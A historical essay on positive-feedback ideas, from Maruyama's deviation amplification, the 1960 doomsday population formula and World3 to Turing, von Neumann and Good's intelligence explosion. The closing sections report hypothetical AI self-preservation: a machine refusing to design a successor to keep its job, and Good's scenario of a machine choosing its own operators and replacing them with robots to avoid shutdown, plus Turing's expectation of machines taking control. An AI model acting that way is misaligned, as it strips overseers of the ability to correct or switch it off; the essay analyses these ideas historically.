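His use of population genetics is less reliable. Citing the geneticist Sewall Wright, he wrote that in a small population a chance deviation, once started, continues in the same direction. Wright's theory doesn't imply this. If a gene that makes no difference to survival has spread by luck from 50 to 60 percent of a population, it is as likely to become rarer in the next generation as more common. Small populations do diverge from one another, but the part of the divergence caused by chance doesn't require feedback.

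Maruyama also tried to explain how an embryo's genes can specify an adult body when they seem to contain too little information to describe it. He proposed that the genes contain rules for growth instead of a description. To illustrate this, he invented a flat organism made of green, red, yellow and blue squares. Each strip of colour grows by one square at each end in every unit of time. It grows straight until it has at least four squares of its colour in a row, and then turns left. If another strip blocks its way, it turns left or right depending on that strip's colour. Starting from four short strips, the organism stops growing after 44 units of time. Its final pattern is complicated and would take much longer to describe than the rules.

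The model supports his point about genes. It is less convincing as an example of positive feedback, because each end grows at a constant rate until it runs out of room, and growth does not speed up further growth. His statement that the process generates information is also doubtful. Anyone who has the rules and the starting positions can reconstruct the whole pattern, so in one sense the pattern contains no more information than those rules and positions. He was more convincing when he observed that it is much harder to work backwards from the finished pattern to the rules, and that historians and psychiatrists face the same problem.

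Maruyama saw harm in some amplifying loops, such as vicious circles of poverty and international conflict. Two people can drive each other into a quarrel that becomes permanent, and a neurotic person's loss of confidence leads to poor performance, which reduces confidence further. If mutations spread too fast, a species may become extinct before it finds conditions that suit its new characteristics. These cases take up little of the paper, and his remedy for mental illness was more amplification. He thought a therapist should break the fixed pattern and start a new deviation in a better direction, whereas Wiener looked for a regulator when faced with a runaway process.

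Near the end of the paper, Maruyama suggested an engineering use, "a machine which invents". A machine that works by trial and error can go in any direction but wastes most of its effort. One that amplifies its first idea is efficient but can't change direction once it has started. He proposed combining the two and adding negative feedback. Random variation would supply ideas, amplification would develop some of them, and negative feedback would keep the machine on a relevant idea and bring the others back to it for synthesis. He thought creative people worked in much the same way.

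Maruyama's proposal was a one-paragraph sketch, with no design or test. The hardest part is that the machine needs a standard of relevance to stay with a relevant idea, and Maruyama didn't explain where that standard would come from. He published the proposal two years before Good's paper on the intelligence explosion, but his machine amplifies ideas without becoming more capable itself, and he did not suggest that it might invent better inventing machines.

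### Amplification and the second law of thermodynamics

Maruyama's most ambitious claim was that deviation amplification explained how living things go against the second law of thermodynamics. The law implies that an isolated system tends toward its most probable states, which are generally the most uniform ones. For example, a hot and a cold object in contact end up equally warm. Maruyama called the growth of a city a process "against the second law" because it makes a plain less uniform, and he believed living things did the same. Scientists already had an explanation, that organisms are not isolated systems, but he dismissed it as a way of ignoring the question.

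The answer he dismissed is correct. The law, even as he stated it, covers isolated systems, and a plain is not isolated, because it takes in sunlight and gives off heat. When a kilogram of water freezes at 0°C in the crack in the rock, its entropy, a measure of disorder, falls by about 1,223 joules per degree. The water also gives off 334,000 joules of heat. If the surrounding rock is at −5°C, that heat raises the rock's entropy by about 1,246 joules per degree. Total entropy therefore rises by about 23 joules per degree, which is consistent with the law.

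Later research on self-organization followed this line. In a 1983 paper for a System Dynamics Society conference, Erik Mosekilde and colleagues explained that structure can form spontaneously in systems that are open to energy and far from equilibrium, and that the energy supplied is used to build and maintain that structure.

Maruyama had a point, though, when he wrote that openness does not identify the process that builds the structure. A stone in the sun is also an open system, but no structure grows in it. The flow of energy makes order possible, and positive feedback can explain why a small irregularity grows into a large structure instead of fading. But positive feedback doesn't always build structure. In a forest fire, heat ignites more wood, which produces more heat, and what remains is much simpler than the forest was.

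### Had cyberneticians neglected it?

Maruyama admitted that the idea was older than cybernetics, but its history is longer than he suggested. In an abstract for the System Dynamics Society's 1983 conference, George Richardson wrote that loops of mutual causality appeared explicitly in social science by the mid-1800s, and implicitly, as adjustment mechanisms, in the 1700s. He also distinguished two twentieth-century traditions of feedback thought, one from the cybernetics movement and the other from engineers who worked on servomechanisms, devices that use feedback to control a machine's position or speed.

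Richardson wrote his doctoral thesis, *The evolution of the feedback concept in American social science* (1985), under Jay Forrester, the founder of system dynamics, which uses computers to model feedback in companies and societies. Richardson placed that field in the servomechanisms tradition, so he had a reason to emphasize that not all feedback thinking descended from Wiener. The distinction still matters for Maruyama's complaint, because criticism of Wiener's followers need not apply to everyone who studied feedback. In his 1968 article *Industrial Dynamics—After the First Decade*, Forrester traced puzzling behaviour in management and economics to systems that contain many feedback loops, both positive and negative.

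Maruyama's complaint is too broad even for the cyberneticians, since Bateson and Wiener both wrote at length about runaway. But they mostly treated it as a problem, and Maruyama was more justified in saying that they had neglected amplification as a source of structure.

At least one important exception came from outside Wiener's group. In 1952 the mathematician Alan Turing showed how two chemicals that react and spread through a uniform tissue could turn tiny irregularities into a regular pattern of spots or stripes. His paper was about morphogenesis in the biologists' sense. Maruyama did not cite it, although it supplied the mathematics missing from his example of a growing city, including the inhibition that keeps the centres apart.

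By 1988 more than 230 publications had cited *The Second Cybernetics*, a respectable total for a paper that ten journals had turned down. Its author was not satisfied. Maruyama wrote that readers had understood the quantitative part at once but had almost entirely missed his view that variety is indispensable, desirable and increasing, and he wrote further papers to explain it. He had also meant "second" in the sense of "a different kind", and was unhappy when other authors announced a third and a fourth cybernetics. (The later term "second-order cybernetics" refers to something else, the study of observers as part of the systems they observe.)

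Some later users of Maruyama's vocabulary returned to the older fear of runaway feedback. Principia Cybernetica Web's online glossary entry *Deviation Amplifying Feedback* uses his term but illustrates it with an arms race between two countries that both want peace and don't quite trust each other. It says such a process can end with the system breaking up, reaching a new limit or having to change its structure, and only the last leaves much room for what Maruyama had in mind.

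## Runaway growth in population and world models, 1960 to 1972

The fear of runaway growth had reached the general public by 1960, three years before Maruyama's essay appeared in *American Scientist*. In *Doomsday*, Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) fitted a formula to nearly two thousand years of world population. In the formula, the number of people becomes infinite late in 2026. Two weeks later, Science News published a date for the end of the world in *Humanity to Annihilate Itself on Nov. 13, 2026* (1960).

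Heinz von Foerster, a physicist from Vienna, belonged to the inner circle of cybernetics. He recalled in *Understanding Understanding* (2003) that Warren McCulloch liked his theory of memory and brought him into the Macy conferences, whose proceedings von Foerster edited. He later spent a sabbatical year with McCulloch and Arturo Rosenblueth. Evelyn Hutchinson, another member of the group, had already drawn a similar curve. According to Taylor, a historian of ecology, Hutchinson ended a 1948 paper on circular causes with a graph of scientific knowledge growing faster than exponentially.

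### A coalition against nature

Von Foerster and colleagues began with a population that has unlimited food and no predators, and so grows exponentially. When its members have to compete for food, the growth rate per head (births minus deaths) falls as numbers rise, and growth levels off. Fruit flies in milk bottles and bacteria in dishes behave roughly like this.

In "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" (1960), Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot suggested that humans might differ from other species because they communicate. People could form coalitions until the whole species was in effect a single player in a game against nature. A larger population would then protect itself better and live better, so its growth rate per head would rise. The doomsday formula needs a coalition of everybody that never breaks up, but Wiener had used game theory to argue that coalitions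 generally end in betrayal.

Suppose the growth rate per head is proportional to the population N, so that it equals cN. Then

dN/dt = cN²

Dividing both sides by N² shows that 1/N falls at the constant rate c. A quantity that falls at a constant rate reaches zero at a definite time T, and as 1/N approaches zero, N becomes infinite. With C standing for 1/c, the solution is

N = C/(T − t)

The population doubles whenever the time left until T halves, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before. The table compares this hyperbolic growth with exponential growth. Both populations start at 1 and first double after 50 years.

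| Year | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 25 | 1.41 | 1.33 |
| 50 | 2 | 2 |
| 75 | 2.83 | 4 |
| 90 | 3.48 | 10 |
| 99 | 3.94 | 100 |
| 100 | 4 | Infinite |

The hyperbolic population is actually the smaller of the two for the first half of its history.

To test the idea, von Foerster and colleagues collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to the 1950s. They let the data determine the power in the formula as well as the two constants, and found

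N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

The power is so close to 1 that this is almost exactly the simple case above. The estimates typically deviated from the curve by about 7 percent. The date 2026.87 corresponds to 13 November 2026, a Friday and von Foerster's birthday. The margin of error was five and a half years either way, so he can't have meant the day very seriously.

They did mean the trend seriously. By their calculation, Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. Their own extrapolation extended the record by only 4 percent. Extended backward, the formula puts the first human being about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed. They cheerfully acknowledged this, remarking that the assumption of communication loses its meaning that far back.

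### What the formula left out

The paper set off a long argument in *Science*. Robertson, Bond and colleagues (1961) debated it the following March in *Doomsday*. The usual objection to such forecasts is that food will run out. The original paper replied that technology had kept up with population for over 100 generations and would probably do so for three more. It predicted that our great-great-grandchildren would "be squeezed to death" rather than starve.

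Human biology sets a tighter limit than food or space. Hardly any country has ever had more than about 50 births a year per thousand people, so even if nobody died, a population could grow by only 5 percent a year. The formula's growth rate passes that limit in 2007. Extreme crowding also comes very late in the formula. In the middle of 2025 it gives 131 billion people, or about 2,500 per square mile of land, which is still less crowded than Bangladesh.

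The close fit is also weak evidence for the coalition. Many of the 24 points are educated guesses, since nobody counted the world's people in the year 1000, and a different mechanism could produce the same curve. The obvious alternative is falling death rates, which raise the growth rate for a while, but a death rate can't fall below zero, so this acceleration has to end. The paper also assumed that the growth rate reflects the standard of living, but in 1960 population was already growing more slowly in most rich countries than in poor ones.

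The date has now passed. These are the formula's values for the middle of each year, beside United Nations estimates, in billions:

| Year | Formula | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| 2000 | 7.0 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 11.2 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 28.6 | 7.9 |
| 2025 | 131 | 8.2 |

For a long time the forecast looked too cautious. In *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, the mathematician Brad Willms noted that population was still ahead of the forecast in 1994, halfway to the date. On present estimates, the actual and predicted populations were almost equal by then, and the prediction soon rose well above the actual figure. The world's growth rate had already peaked at a little over 2 percent a year in the 1960s, and in the mid-1970s it fell below the rate the formula required. On 13 November 2026, about 8.3 billion people were alive, and their number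 was growing by less than 1 percent a year.

Growth slowed because women had fewer children, about 2.2 each today, down from 5 in the early 1960s. Contraception, schooling, city life and better child survival all contributed, and China also used coercion. Von Foerster and colleagues had proposed a "peoplo-stat", a thermostat for population, to hold the average family to just over two children, and they mentioned heavy taxes on larger families as one way to do it. Most countries reached or came near that size without one. The cities and schools that people built together reduced births, so the supposed coalition contained a negative-feedback loop that the formula had left out.

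In *1960*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2019) describes the same history as a feedback loop between people and technology that eventually broke. More people made more discoveries, and those discoveries made it possible to feed more people. The loop broke when population stopped growing in response to technology. The equation remains useful, and later writers have applied similar ones to AI research.

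### Hardin on the edge of regulation

In *The Cybernetics of Competition* (1963), the biologist Garrett Hardin compared Adam Smith's market with Thomas Malthus's theory of population. He saw negative feedback in both, correcting a high price in one and an excess of people in the other. Hardin added that this regulation works only within a range he called the "homeostatic plateau", and that positive feedback takes over outside it.

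Body temperature is a good example. A person who is slightly cold shivers and warms up. A person who is extremely cold stops shivering, the metabolism slows, and the body produces even less heat. A simple equation with this behaviour is

dx/dt = −0.1x + 0.001x³

Here x is the deviation from normal. The first term is larger when x is below 10, so the system recovers, but above 10 it runs away. A long record of recoveries is therefore limited reassurance, because all of them may have started from deviations below 10.

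Hardin also thought that competition could destroy itself. In an April 1960 article on competition between species, he imagined a bank that pays one customer 2 percent interest and another 2.01 percent. Whenever their combined savings reach two million dollars, the bank takes half from each. The second customer eventually owns everything. Hardin's 1963 essay applied the same reasoning to companies, where the result is a monopoly. The reasoning is sound if the advantage never changes, but the process can be very slow. If the two customers start equal, the second needs about 47,000 years to own 99 percent of the money. Even at 3 percent interest he would need about 470 years, and few companies keep an advantage that long.

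The Garrett Hardin Society's *Articles by Garrett Hardin* (2001) lists four reprints by 1973 of the essay, one of them in a collection on systems research for behavioural scientists. Hardin's *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968) had about a hundred reprints. In its central example, herdsmen ruin a shared pasture because each sensibly keeps adding cattle, since he gets the whole profit from an extra animal but bears only part of the damage.

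### Bateson on conscious purpose

Gregory Bateson went further and blamed purpose itself. In lectures and papers between 1968 and 1971, most of which he reprinted in *Steps to an Ecology of Mind*, he argued that what people consciously notice depends on what they want. Someone who wants D finds that B leads to C and C leads to D, so they do B. But B, C and D are usually part of a longer circuit that leads back to B. A person who sees only the part from B to D may disable whatever was keeping the whole circuit steady.

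Bateson retold the story of Eden to make the point. Adam and Eve want an apple that is out of reach, so they stack two boxes and climb up. They are delighted to discover planning and begin to plan everything they do. Before long the topsoil disappears, some plants become weeds and some animals become pests. Adam has to work hard for his food and concludes that God is vengeful.

Bateson used the pesticide DDT as a real example of runaway feedback in testimony to a committee of the Hawaii senate in 1970. People adopted DDT to protect crops and to save soldiers and others from malaria, and it did both. It also poisoned the birds and other animals that ate insects, while the insects became resistant. By then more people depended on the larger harvests and an industry depended on the sales, so the natural response was to spray more. Bateson thought growth in population, growth in technology and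 arrogance toward nature each encouraged the others. He believed reversing any one of them might be enough to save the situation.

Pesticide use combines two dangers that are easy to treat as alternatives, goal-seeking and runaway feedback. By the 1943 definition of purpose, a farmer who sprays when insects appear and stops when they are gone is a negative-feedback device. But each spraying leaves fewer predators and a more resistant insect population, so the next outbreak is worse. The spraying is therefore part of a runaway loop, and a more powerful spray speeds it up. Wiener's bottle factory did harm because its goal was wrong, whereas the farmer has a reasonable goal but does harm by pursuing it without seeing the rest of the loop.

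The history of DDT is better evidence for this mechanism than for Bateson's pessimism about conscious purpose. Scientists traced the damage, the biologist Rachel Carson made it public in 1962, and the United States banned most uses ten years later. People planned that correction consciously. Bateson hoped that art, religion, love and contact with animals would give people a sense of the whole circuit, but that effect is hard to test. He also knew that a campaign against purposive thinking would itself depend on such thinking.

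### Building a model of the world

In 1970 the Club of Rome, a private group of industrialists, officials and scientists, looked for a way to study the world's problems as a whole. Jay Forrester of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology offered his computer method, system dynamics, and described a first model in *World Dynamics* (1971). A team under his colleague Dennis Meadows built a larger one, World3. The Club of Rome's *The Limits to Growth* (1972) presented the results to a general audience and sold millions of copies.

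World3 contains about a hundred causal links, but two positive loops drive it:

- More people have more babies, who grow up and become parents.
- More industrial capital (factories and machines) produces more output, and part of that output is new capital.

Deaths counteract the first loop, and wear on machines counteracts the second. In 1650 the world had about half a billion people, and the population was growing by 0.3 percent a year. By 1970 it had 3.6 billion and was growing by 2.1 percent a year. The book called this growth "super-exponential", a term von Foerster might also have used, but explained it differently. Medicine and public health had lowered the death rate while the birth rate had fallen only slightly, so the positive loop became more dominant.

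Food, resources and pollution connect the two loops to the physical limits of the planet. The "standard run" assumes no great change in people's values or in the way the system has worked since 1900. Industry expands until it uses up the richest ores. Extracting poorer ores takes more capital, which leaves less for new factories. Eventually investment can't replace the machines that wear out, and industry collapses. Farming, which by then depends on fertilizer and fuel, collapses with it. Population keeps rising for a while, then falls as food and medical care run short.

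The team then removed the limits one at a time, with most of the changes starting in 1975:

| Change to the model | What ends growth |
|---|---|
| None (standard run) | Shortage of resources |
| Twice the resources | Pollution |
| Also recycling, so that industry needs a quarter of the raw material | Pollution |
| Also a quarter of the pollution per unit of output | Shortage of food |
| Also twice the yield from land | Pollution, because industry grows so much |
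| Also perfect voluntary birth control | Eroded land, scarce resources and pollution together |

Doubling the resources achieves little because their use keeps growing. A stock that would last 250 years at a constant rate of use lasts only about 60 if use grows by 4 percent a year, and twice that stock lasts about 76. The book made a similar point with a French riddle about a water lily that doubles in size every day and covers a pond in 30 days, so half the pond is still clear on the 29th day.

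### Why delay leads to overshoot

In World3, growth leads to collapse because the response to a limit comes late. Children already born will become parents, and power stations take years to build. If births fell as soon as food became scarce, population would level off at the limit. If population grows by 2 percent a year and people take 30 years to notice the limit and respond, population ends up about 80 percent above it. If industry grows at 7 percent a year, the rate of the 1960s, a delay of only 20 years takes it to almost four times the limit.

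What happens next depends on whether the excess population lowers the limit. If it doesn't, population can decline gradually to a level the land can support. But if hungry people farm their soil until it erodes, the limit falls while population is still above it, and population declines much further.

Meadows, Meadows and colleagues argued in *The Limits to Growth* that collapse was avoidable. They considered overshoot from delayed decisions a real problem, but one that society could easily solve if it decided to act. In some runs of their model, holding population and capital steady and adding the new technologies prevented collapse, but the same policies came too late if they were postponed until 2000.

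### Critics and later data

The economist William Nordhaus complained that Forrester had tested hardly any of the relationships in *World Dynamics* against data. The Club of Rome's team had collected more data, but conceded that much of it was incomplete. They argued that the structure of the loops matters much more than the exact numbers, which might change the date of a collapse but not whether one occurs. This is too strong as a general rule, because the three cities used above to illustrate Maruyama's diagram have the same loops, but only one of them runs away. The team did vary some of the numbers in World3, so the claim may hold for that model, but it has to be tested for each model.

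A group at the University of Sussex raised a more damaging objection in 1973. The runs treat most new technologies as single improvements, while the economy grows every year. If a technology cuts pollution per unit of output to a quarter, 4 percent annual growth brings total pollution back to its old level in about 35 years. If pollution per unit of output instead fell by 4 percent every year, total pollution would never rise. The Sussex group found that such modest but continuous progress was enough to prevent the collapse.

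Much of the dispute is therefore about how long improvement can continue. Some evidence supports the Club of Rome book. At one sugar plant, removing all the organic waste from the water would cost 100 times as much as removing 30 percent. Such costs make endless improvement unlikely in any single process, but they don't rule out switching to another. The sequel, *Beyond the Limits*, acknowledged that World3 is much simpler than the real world, and kept the warning.

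Some of the book's population projections were too high. It projected about 7 billion people in 2000, but there were 6.2 billion. It also projected that, if fertility fell no faster than before, there would be four people in 2030 for every one alive in 1970, or over 14 billion. Fertility fell faster, and the likely figure for 2030 is now about 8.6 billion. But the book's central statement was that, without a major change, growth "will certainly stop within the next century, at the latest", and that period does not end until 2072.

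In 2008 the Australian researcher Graham Turner compared thirty years of data with three of the runs and found that the standard run fitted best. Gaya Herrington repeated the comparison in 2021 with a later version of World3 and found that two runs fitted about equally well, one in which pollution causes a collapse and one in which rapid technical progress prevents it. These two runs hardly differ before about 2020, so the data so far mostly match their period of growth, which few people disputed.

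## From critical-mass comparisons to Good's intelligence explosion, 1950 to 1965

World3 and the doomsday formula both describe loops that run through people. I. J. Good published a description of a loop of machines that design machines in 1959, a year before the doomsday formula appeared. During the previous decade, several writers in or near cybernetics had come close to the same idea by comparing minds to atomic piles or planning machines that build machines. Whether any of these could run away depends on what returns to the start of the loop. An amplifier that makes a signal a million times stronger will not run away if none of its output returns to its input.

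### Turing's atomic pile

In an atomic pile, an early kind of nuclear reactor, a neutron that splits a uranium atom releases two or three more neutrons. Some of these split further atoms, while others escape through the surface or hit atoms that absorb them without splitting. A bigger pile has less surface relative to its volume, so a smaller share escapes. Above a certain size, the critical size, each neutron leads on average to more than one new neutron, and the reaction grows.

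Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, used the analogy of an atomic pile to answer Ada Lovelace's objection that a machine can only do what people tell it to do. On her view, an idea put into a machine has some effect and then fades, like a neutron entering a pile below the critical size. Turing thought most human minds were "subcritical" too, producing on average less than one idea in response to each idea presented to them. He thought a smallish proportion were "supercritical" and might turn one idea into a whole theory. He then asked whether a machine could be made supercritical.

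His average is the same quantity as the loop gain, but a gain above one does not guarantee a runaway. If the replies come independently and at random, about two in three of the ideas put into a mind with a gain of 1.2 die out by chance, so even a supercritical mind would usually seem dull.

The loop is closed because ideas lead to more ideas, but the mind itself doesn't improve, just as neutrons multiply in a pile without making it larger. Turing's machine would become more capable only if some of its ideas were about how to think. He allowed for a little of this when he imagined a learning machine that follows rules, such as preferring a method proved to be quicker, and might work out some of these rules for itself.

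Turing came closer to describing a design loop when he discussed how to build such a machine. He proposed to write a program for a child's mind and educate it. The experimenter would teach one child machine, see how well it learned, and then try another. Turing compared this to evolution, with the experimenter's judgment in place of natural selection. He hoped this process would be faster than evolution, because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can probably think of a change that will fix it. Turing's process would become Good's loop if a machine took over the experimenter's job, but Turing gave that job to a person.

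Turing did not think his comparison proved anything, and classed it among "recitations tending to produce belief". He went further in a 1951 talk, which Luke Muehlhauser quotes in *AI Risk & Opportunity* (lukeprog, 2012), a timeline of early ideas about AI risk. Turing thought that machines would not take long to "outstrip our feeble powers", and that people should expect them to take control at some stage. One of his reasons was that machines could sharpen their wits by conversing with each other. This is a closed loop in which ability itself grows, though through conversation rather than the design of new machines.

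### Von Neumann's threshold of complexity

In lectures at the University of Illinois in December 1949, published as part of *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966), von Neumann set out two convictions that contradict each other. One is that machines should produce only simpler machines, since a machine tool must in some way contain a full description of its product as well as the rules for making it. The other is that living things reproduce, and over the course of evolution simple organisms have had far more complicated descendants.

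Von Neumann concluded that there must be a "critical size" below which a machine can only make simpler machines. Above it, the process "can become explosive" if properly arranged, with each automaton producing others more complex and capable than itself. He guessed that the threshold was in the millions of parts, if the parts were as simple as switches, girders and artificial muscles.

He supported this with a design for a machine that reproduces. The machine floats among loose parts and has three components. Component A builds any machine from a coded description, using up the description. Component B copies descriptions, and component C controls the other two. When the machine receives a description of itself, C triggers B, which turns the description into two copies. A then uses one copy to build a new machine, and C attaches the other copy to the new machine and releases it.

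The parent no longer has its description, so it can't reproduce again. Only one machine can reproduce at any time, so the loop gain is exactly 1. The book's editor, Arthur Burks, noted that if B makes three copies, the process ends with two complete machines. The number then doubles each generation until the loose parts run out.

Von Neumann relied on random mutations to make his self-reproducing machines more capable as well as more numerous. He added a fourth component, D, which could be any machine and takes no part in reproduction. A random change in the description of A, B or C usually leaves the offspring sterile, while a change in the description of D passes to all later generations. Most surviving changes therefore affect D and leave the building equipment as it was. Copying is a closed loop in this design, but only a very lucky mutation would make a better builder produce an even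 better one.

Von Neumann knew this was unfinished. In a manuscript he began in 1952, he asked whether automata could progress from less efficient to more efficient types, and wrote that the question needed a clearer definition of "efficiency". lukeprog judges that the 1949 lecture "came very close to articulating the idea of intelligence explosion". That is a fair description of the passage about the threshold. But von Neumann's measure was complexity and his example was evolution, and he did not describe a machine that thinks about how to improve its successor.

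### Learning builders and one-way amplifiers

In *Toward Some Circuitry of Ethical Robots*, McCulloch (1952) imagined machines that want to play chess and want to win. Nobody tells them the rules, so they work them out from their opponents, who stop playing when a machine makes an illegal move. Near the end of the paper, he described von Neumann's self-reproducing machine, which he called a "most fascinating proposal", and added that since such a machine can learn, it could make other machines "better adapted to its environment".

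This remark gives improvement a direction, because the builder uses what it has learned instead of waiting for an accident. The loop closes if the better-adapted machine is also a better learner or builder, but McCulloch didn't say whether it would be. Adaptation may also slow down, because a machine that already fits its surroundings has little left to correct. That makes the process look more like steering by error than like an explosion. McCulloch was also looking backward. He suggested that human beings were the product of such a line of robots, going back to "the primordial slime", and that line took billions of years.

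W. Ross Ashby, the British psychiatrist and cybernetician whom Bateson cited on steady states, proposed an "intelligence amplifier" in a 1956 collection, *Automata Studies*. Time's *Intelligence Amplifier* compared it to a bulldozer's engine, which amplifies the driver's muscle power. Ashby began by remarking that any random sequence, if long enough, contains all the answers, and that the difficulty is picking them out. According to Principia Cybernetica Web's *Intelligence Amplification*, such an amplifier increases the power of "appropriate selection" beyond the intelligence of whoever controls it, and one part of the machine generates the possibilities.

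For example, a person who tries one setting every ten seconds needs about 58 days on average to open a combination lock with a million settings, while a machine that tries a thousand a second needs about eight minutes. The machine's owner has to know only what counts as success, which is the lock opening.

This is one-way amplification. The machine is 10,000 times faster than its owner, but opening one lock does not make it better at opening the next. Maruyama's inventing machine of 1963 had the same limit. Ashby's amplifier would become part of a closed loop if someone gave it the problem of selecting a better amplifier. That would require a test of which amplifiers are better, which is much harder to write down than a test of whether a lock is open.

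### Good's argument

Good went from machines that select answers to machines that design other machines. In December 1958, while working for the Royal Naval Scientific Service, he lectured at an IBM laboratory in Yorktown Heights, New York. Most of the lecture was about the perceptron, Frank Rosenblatt's design for a network of artificial neurons that learns to classify visual patterns. The last page of the printed version, Good (1959), *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, is about machines that design machines.

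Once people have a good enough machine, which Good thought might cost $100 million, they can use it to design a better one. "At this point," he wrote, "an 'explosion' will clearly occur." Machines would take over all the problems of science and technology, and nobody would need to work. Good thought the result might be Utopia or the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem, so the important thing was "to give them the aim of serving human beings".

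He also expected little warning. He thought a mechanical brain would probably be of no real use until it was near "the critical size", so people would go from having no very good machine to having a great many exceedingly good ones in a very short time. He therefore wanted more work on imitating intelligence with ordinary computers, which were already having some success. Such work would lengthen the transition and give people a chance to adapt.

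Good returned to the subject in a 1962 essay, *The social implications of artificial intelligence*, and then in the paper that made the phrase famous. Good, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), cites the essay as an earlier statement of the same point. The argument takes up a few lines:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".
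2. Designing machines is one of these activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

The argument depends on such a machine being possible. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century, but he was wrong about the date. He had some reason to be confident that one could be built, because the human cortex has about five billion neurons and he expected artificial ones to be cheap and perhaps a million times faster.

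The move from the second step to the third is less secure than it looks. The definition compares the machine with any one man, but Good himself wrote that many people would have to talk big and others build small before it reached the drawing board. A machine that surpassed every individual engineer might still design more slowly than the thousands who produced it. One answer is to make many copies of the machine, but that would have been expensive at the prices Good had in mind.

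The fourth step requires a premise Good didn't state, that the gain from each round does not shrink too fast. Suppose the first machine has an ability of 100 on some scale, and each machine designs the next. The table shows three families of machines, all of which gain 10 points in the first round.

| Rounds | Each gain is 10% of present ability | Gains of 10, 5, 3.3, 2.5 … | Gains of 10, 5, 2.5, 1.25 … |
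|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 110 | 110 |
| 10 | 259 | 129 | 120 |
| 50 | 11,739 | 145 | 120 |
| 100 | about 1.4 million | 152 | 120 |

Every machine in the table designs a better one, so all three families satisfy Good's third step, but only the first explodes. The second keeps growing but takes more and more rounds to gain each extra point, and the third never gets past 120.

Good's argument also leaves open how long a round takes. Suppose the first round takes a year, and a machine with twice the ability needs half the time. The first family would then complete infinitely many rounds in eleven years, which is hyperbolic growth like that in the doomsday formula. In practice, factories could not build machines that fast. The third family stays below 120 however quickly it completes its rounds.

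Good made two remarks that bear on the missing premise. The first was a reply to the scientist B. V. Bowden, who had said on British television in August 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it is easier to construct human brains by the usual method. Good agreed that building such a machine would be uneconomical, but he thought it "fairly probable" that anyone who could do it could build an ultraintelligent machine for twice the money. He gave no evidence for this optimistic estimate.

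Good also remarked that ingenuity can replace money and complication. A well-designed machine with a billion components might do as well as a carelessly designed one with ten trillion. If so, a machine that improved designs by 10 percent a round could continue for nearly a hundred rounds before reaching the full 10,000-fold saving. The example also implies a limit, since the saving comes from removing carelessness and a careful design has less of it to remove.

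### What might slow the explosion

Good knew that machines might not cooperate, and mentioned a science-fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it doesn't want to lose its job. He replied that such a machine could still acquire new equipment and "gradually improve itself out of all recognition". This works if the machine fears only unemployment, but one attached to its present character might also refuse to be improved. Still, a single selfish machine would delay an intelligence explosion only until somebody built a less selfish one.

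Lack of money was also an obstacle, because Good doubted that anyone would raise the necessary sum without first building the machine. He expected people to get round this by working closely with ordinary computers, and thought that their joint achievements by about 1980 would encourage large grants. This is also a positive-feedback loop, since results attract money that funds further results, and it could start long before any machine could design its own successor.

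Elsewhere in the same paper, Good discussed a runaway process in the brain. He was developing the psychologist Donald Hebb's theory that a thought is a large group of neurons that excite one another. Hebb's student Peter Milner had pointed out that without inhibition the activity would spread through the whole cortex. Good therefore supposed that as the cortex becomes more active, it receives more inhibitory signals from a region deeper in the brain. He called this "negative feedback" and what it controlled the "cerebral atomic reactor". Good thus included a regulator for the chain reaction of thoughts, but for the chain reaction of machines he relied on the machines to behave well.

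### Survival and docility

Good's 1965 paper opens with the claim that "the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine". He expected machines to create social problems, but thought they might also solve them, along with those "created by microbes and men". The paper grew partly out of a talk he gave in Los Angeles in October 1962, the month of the Cuban missile crisis, which may account for some of its urgency.

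Good also tried to estimate the machine's value in money. An economist had valued John Maynard Keynes at £100,000 million or more to the world, and Good suggested that an ultraintelligent machine might be worth a million times as much, or a "megakeynes". He doubted that anyone would spend more than a "millikeynes", £100 million, on building one. On these figures, a one-in-a-billion chance of success would justify the expense.

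But Good added that "the sign is uncertain", because the human race might become redundant. If a bad outcome would do as much harm as a good one would do good, a machine with a 60 percent chance of a good outcome is worth a fifth of a megakeynes on average. With a 40 percent chance, it is worth minus a fifth and is not worth building at any price. The case for building early therefore depends almost entirely on whether the machine will be safe.

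Good addressed control in half a sentence. He wrote that people would never need to invent anything else after the first ultraintelligent machine, as long as it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". This condition is nearly circular, because people would have to trust the machine before they had learned from it how to check it.

Good's 1959 statement was better because it made safety depend on the aim people give the machines. He delivered that lecture a year before Wiener's talk on machines with the wrong purpose. By 1970 Good had returned to motives. In a passage that lukeprog quotes, he explained why being ready to cut off the power would not be enough. The machine could recommend its own operators, choosing older men who would not worry about losing their jobs, and later replace them with robots. He concluded that people must watch the "motivation" of machines,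 as they should with politicians.

### Did the idea come from cybernetics?

Maruyama's work on positive feedback cannot have been the source of Good's "explosion." Maruyama's essay on the subject came out in June 1963, after Good had finished the first draft of his long paper that April. Maruyama's earlier article in *Methodos* dates from 1960, when Good's "explosion" was already in print.

Good's own citations suggest that the idea may be even older. For the intelligence explosion, his 1965 paper cites only three works, all his own: the 1959 report, the 1962 essay, and a 1951 review of a book by Douglas Hartree, an English pioneer of computing. If the review makes the same argument, McCulloch's paper and Ashby's amplifier came too late to inspire it. Von Neumann's lecture came earlier, but the version that contains the words "critical size" and "explosive" was not in print until 1966. His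 milder statement from a 1948 symposium appeared in 1951, and John Kemeny published an article on von Neumann's self-reproducing machines in 1955.

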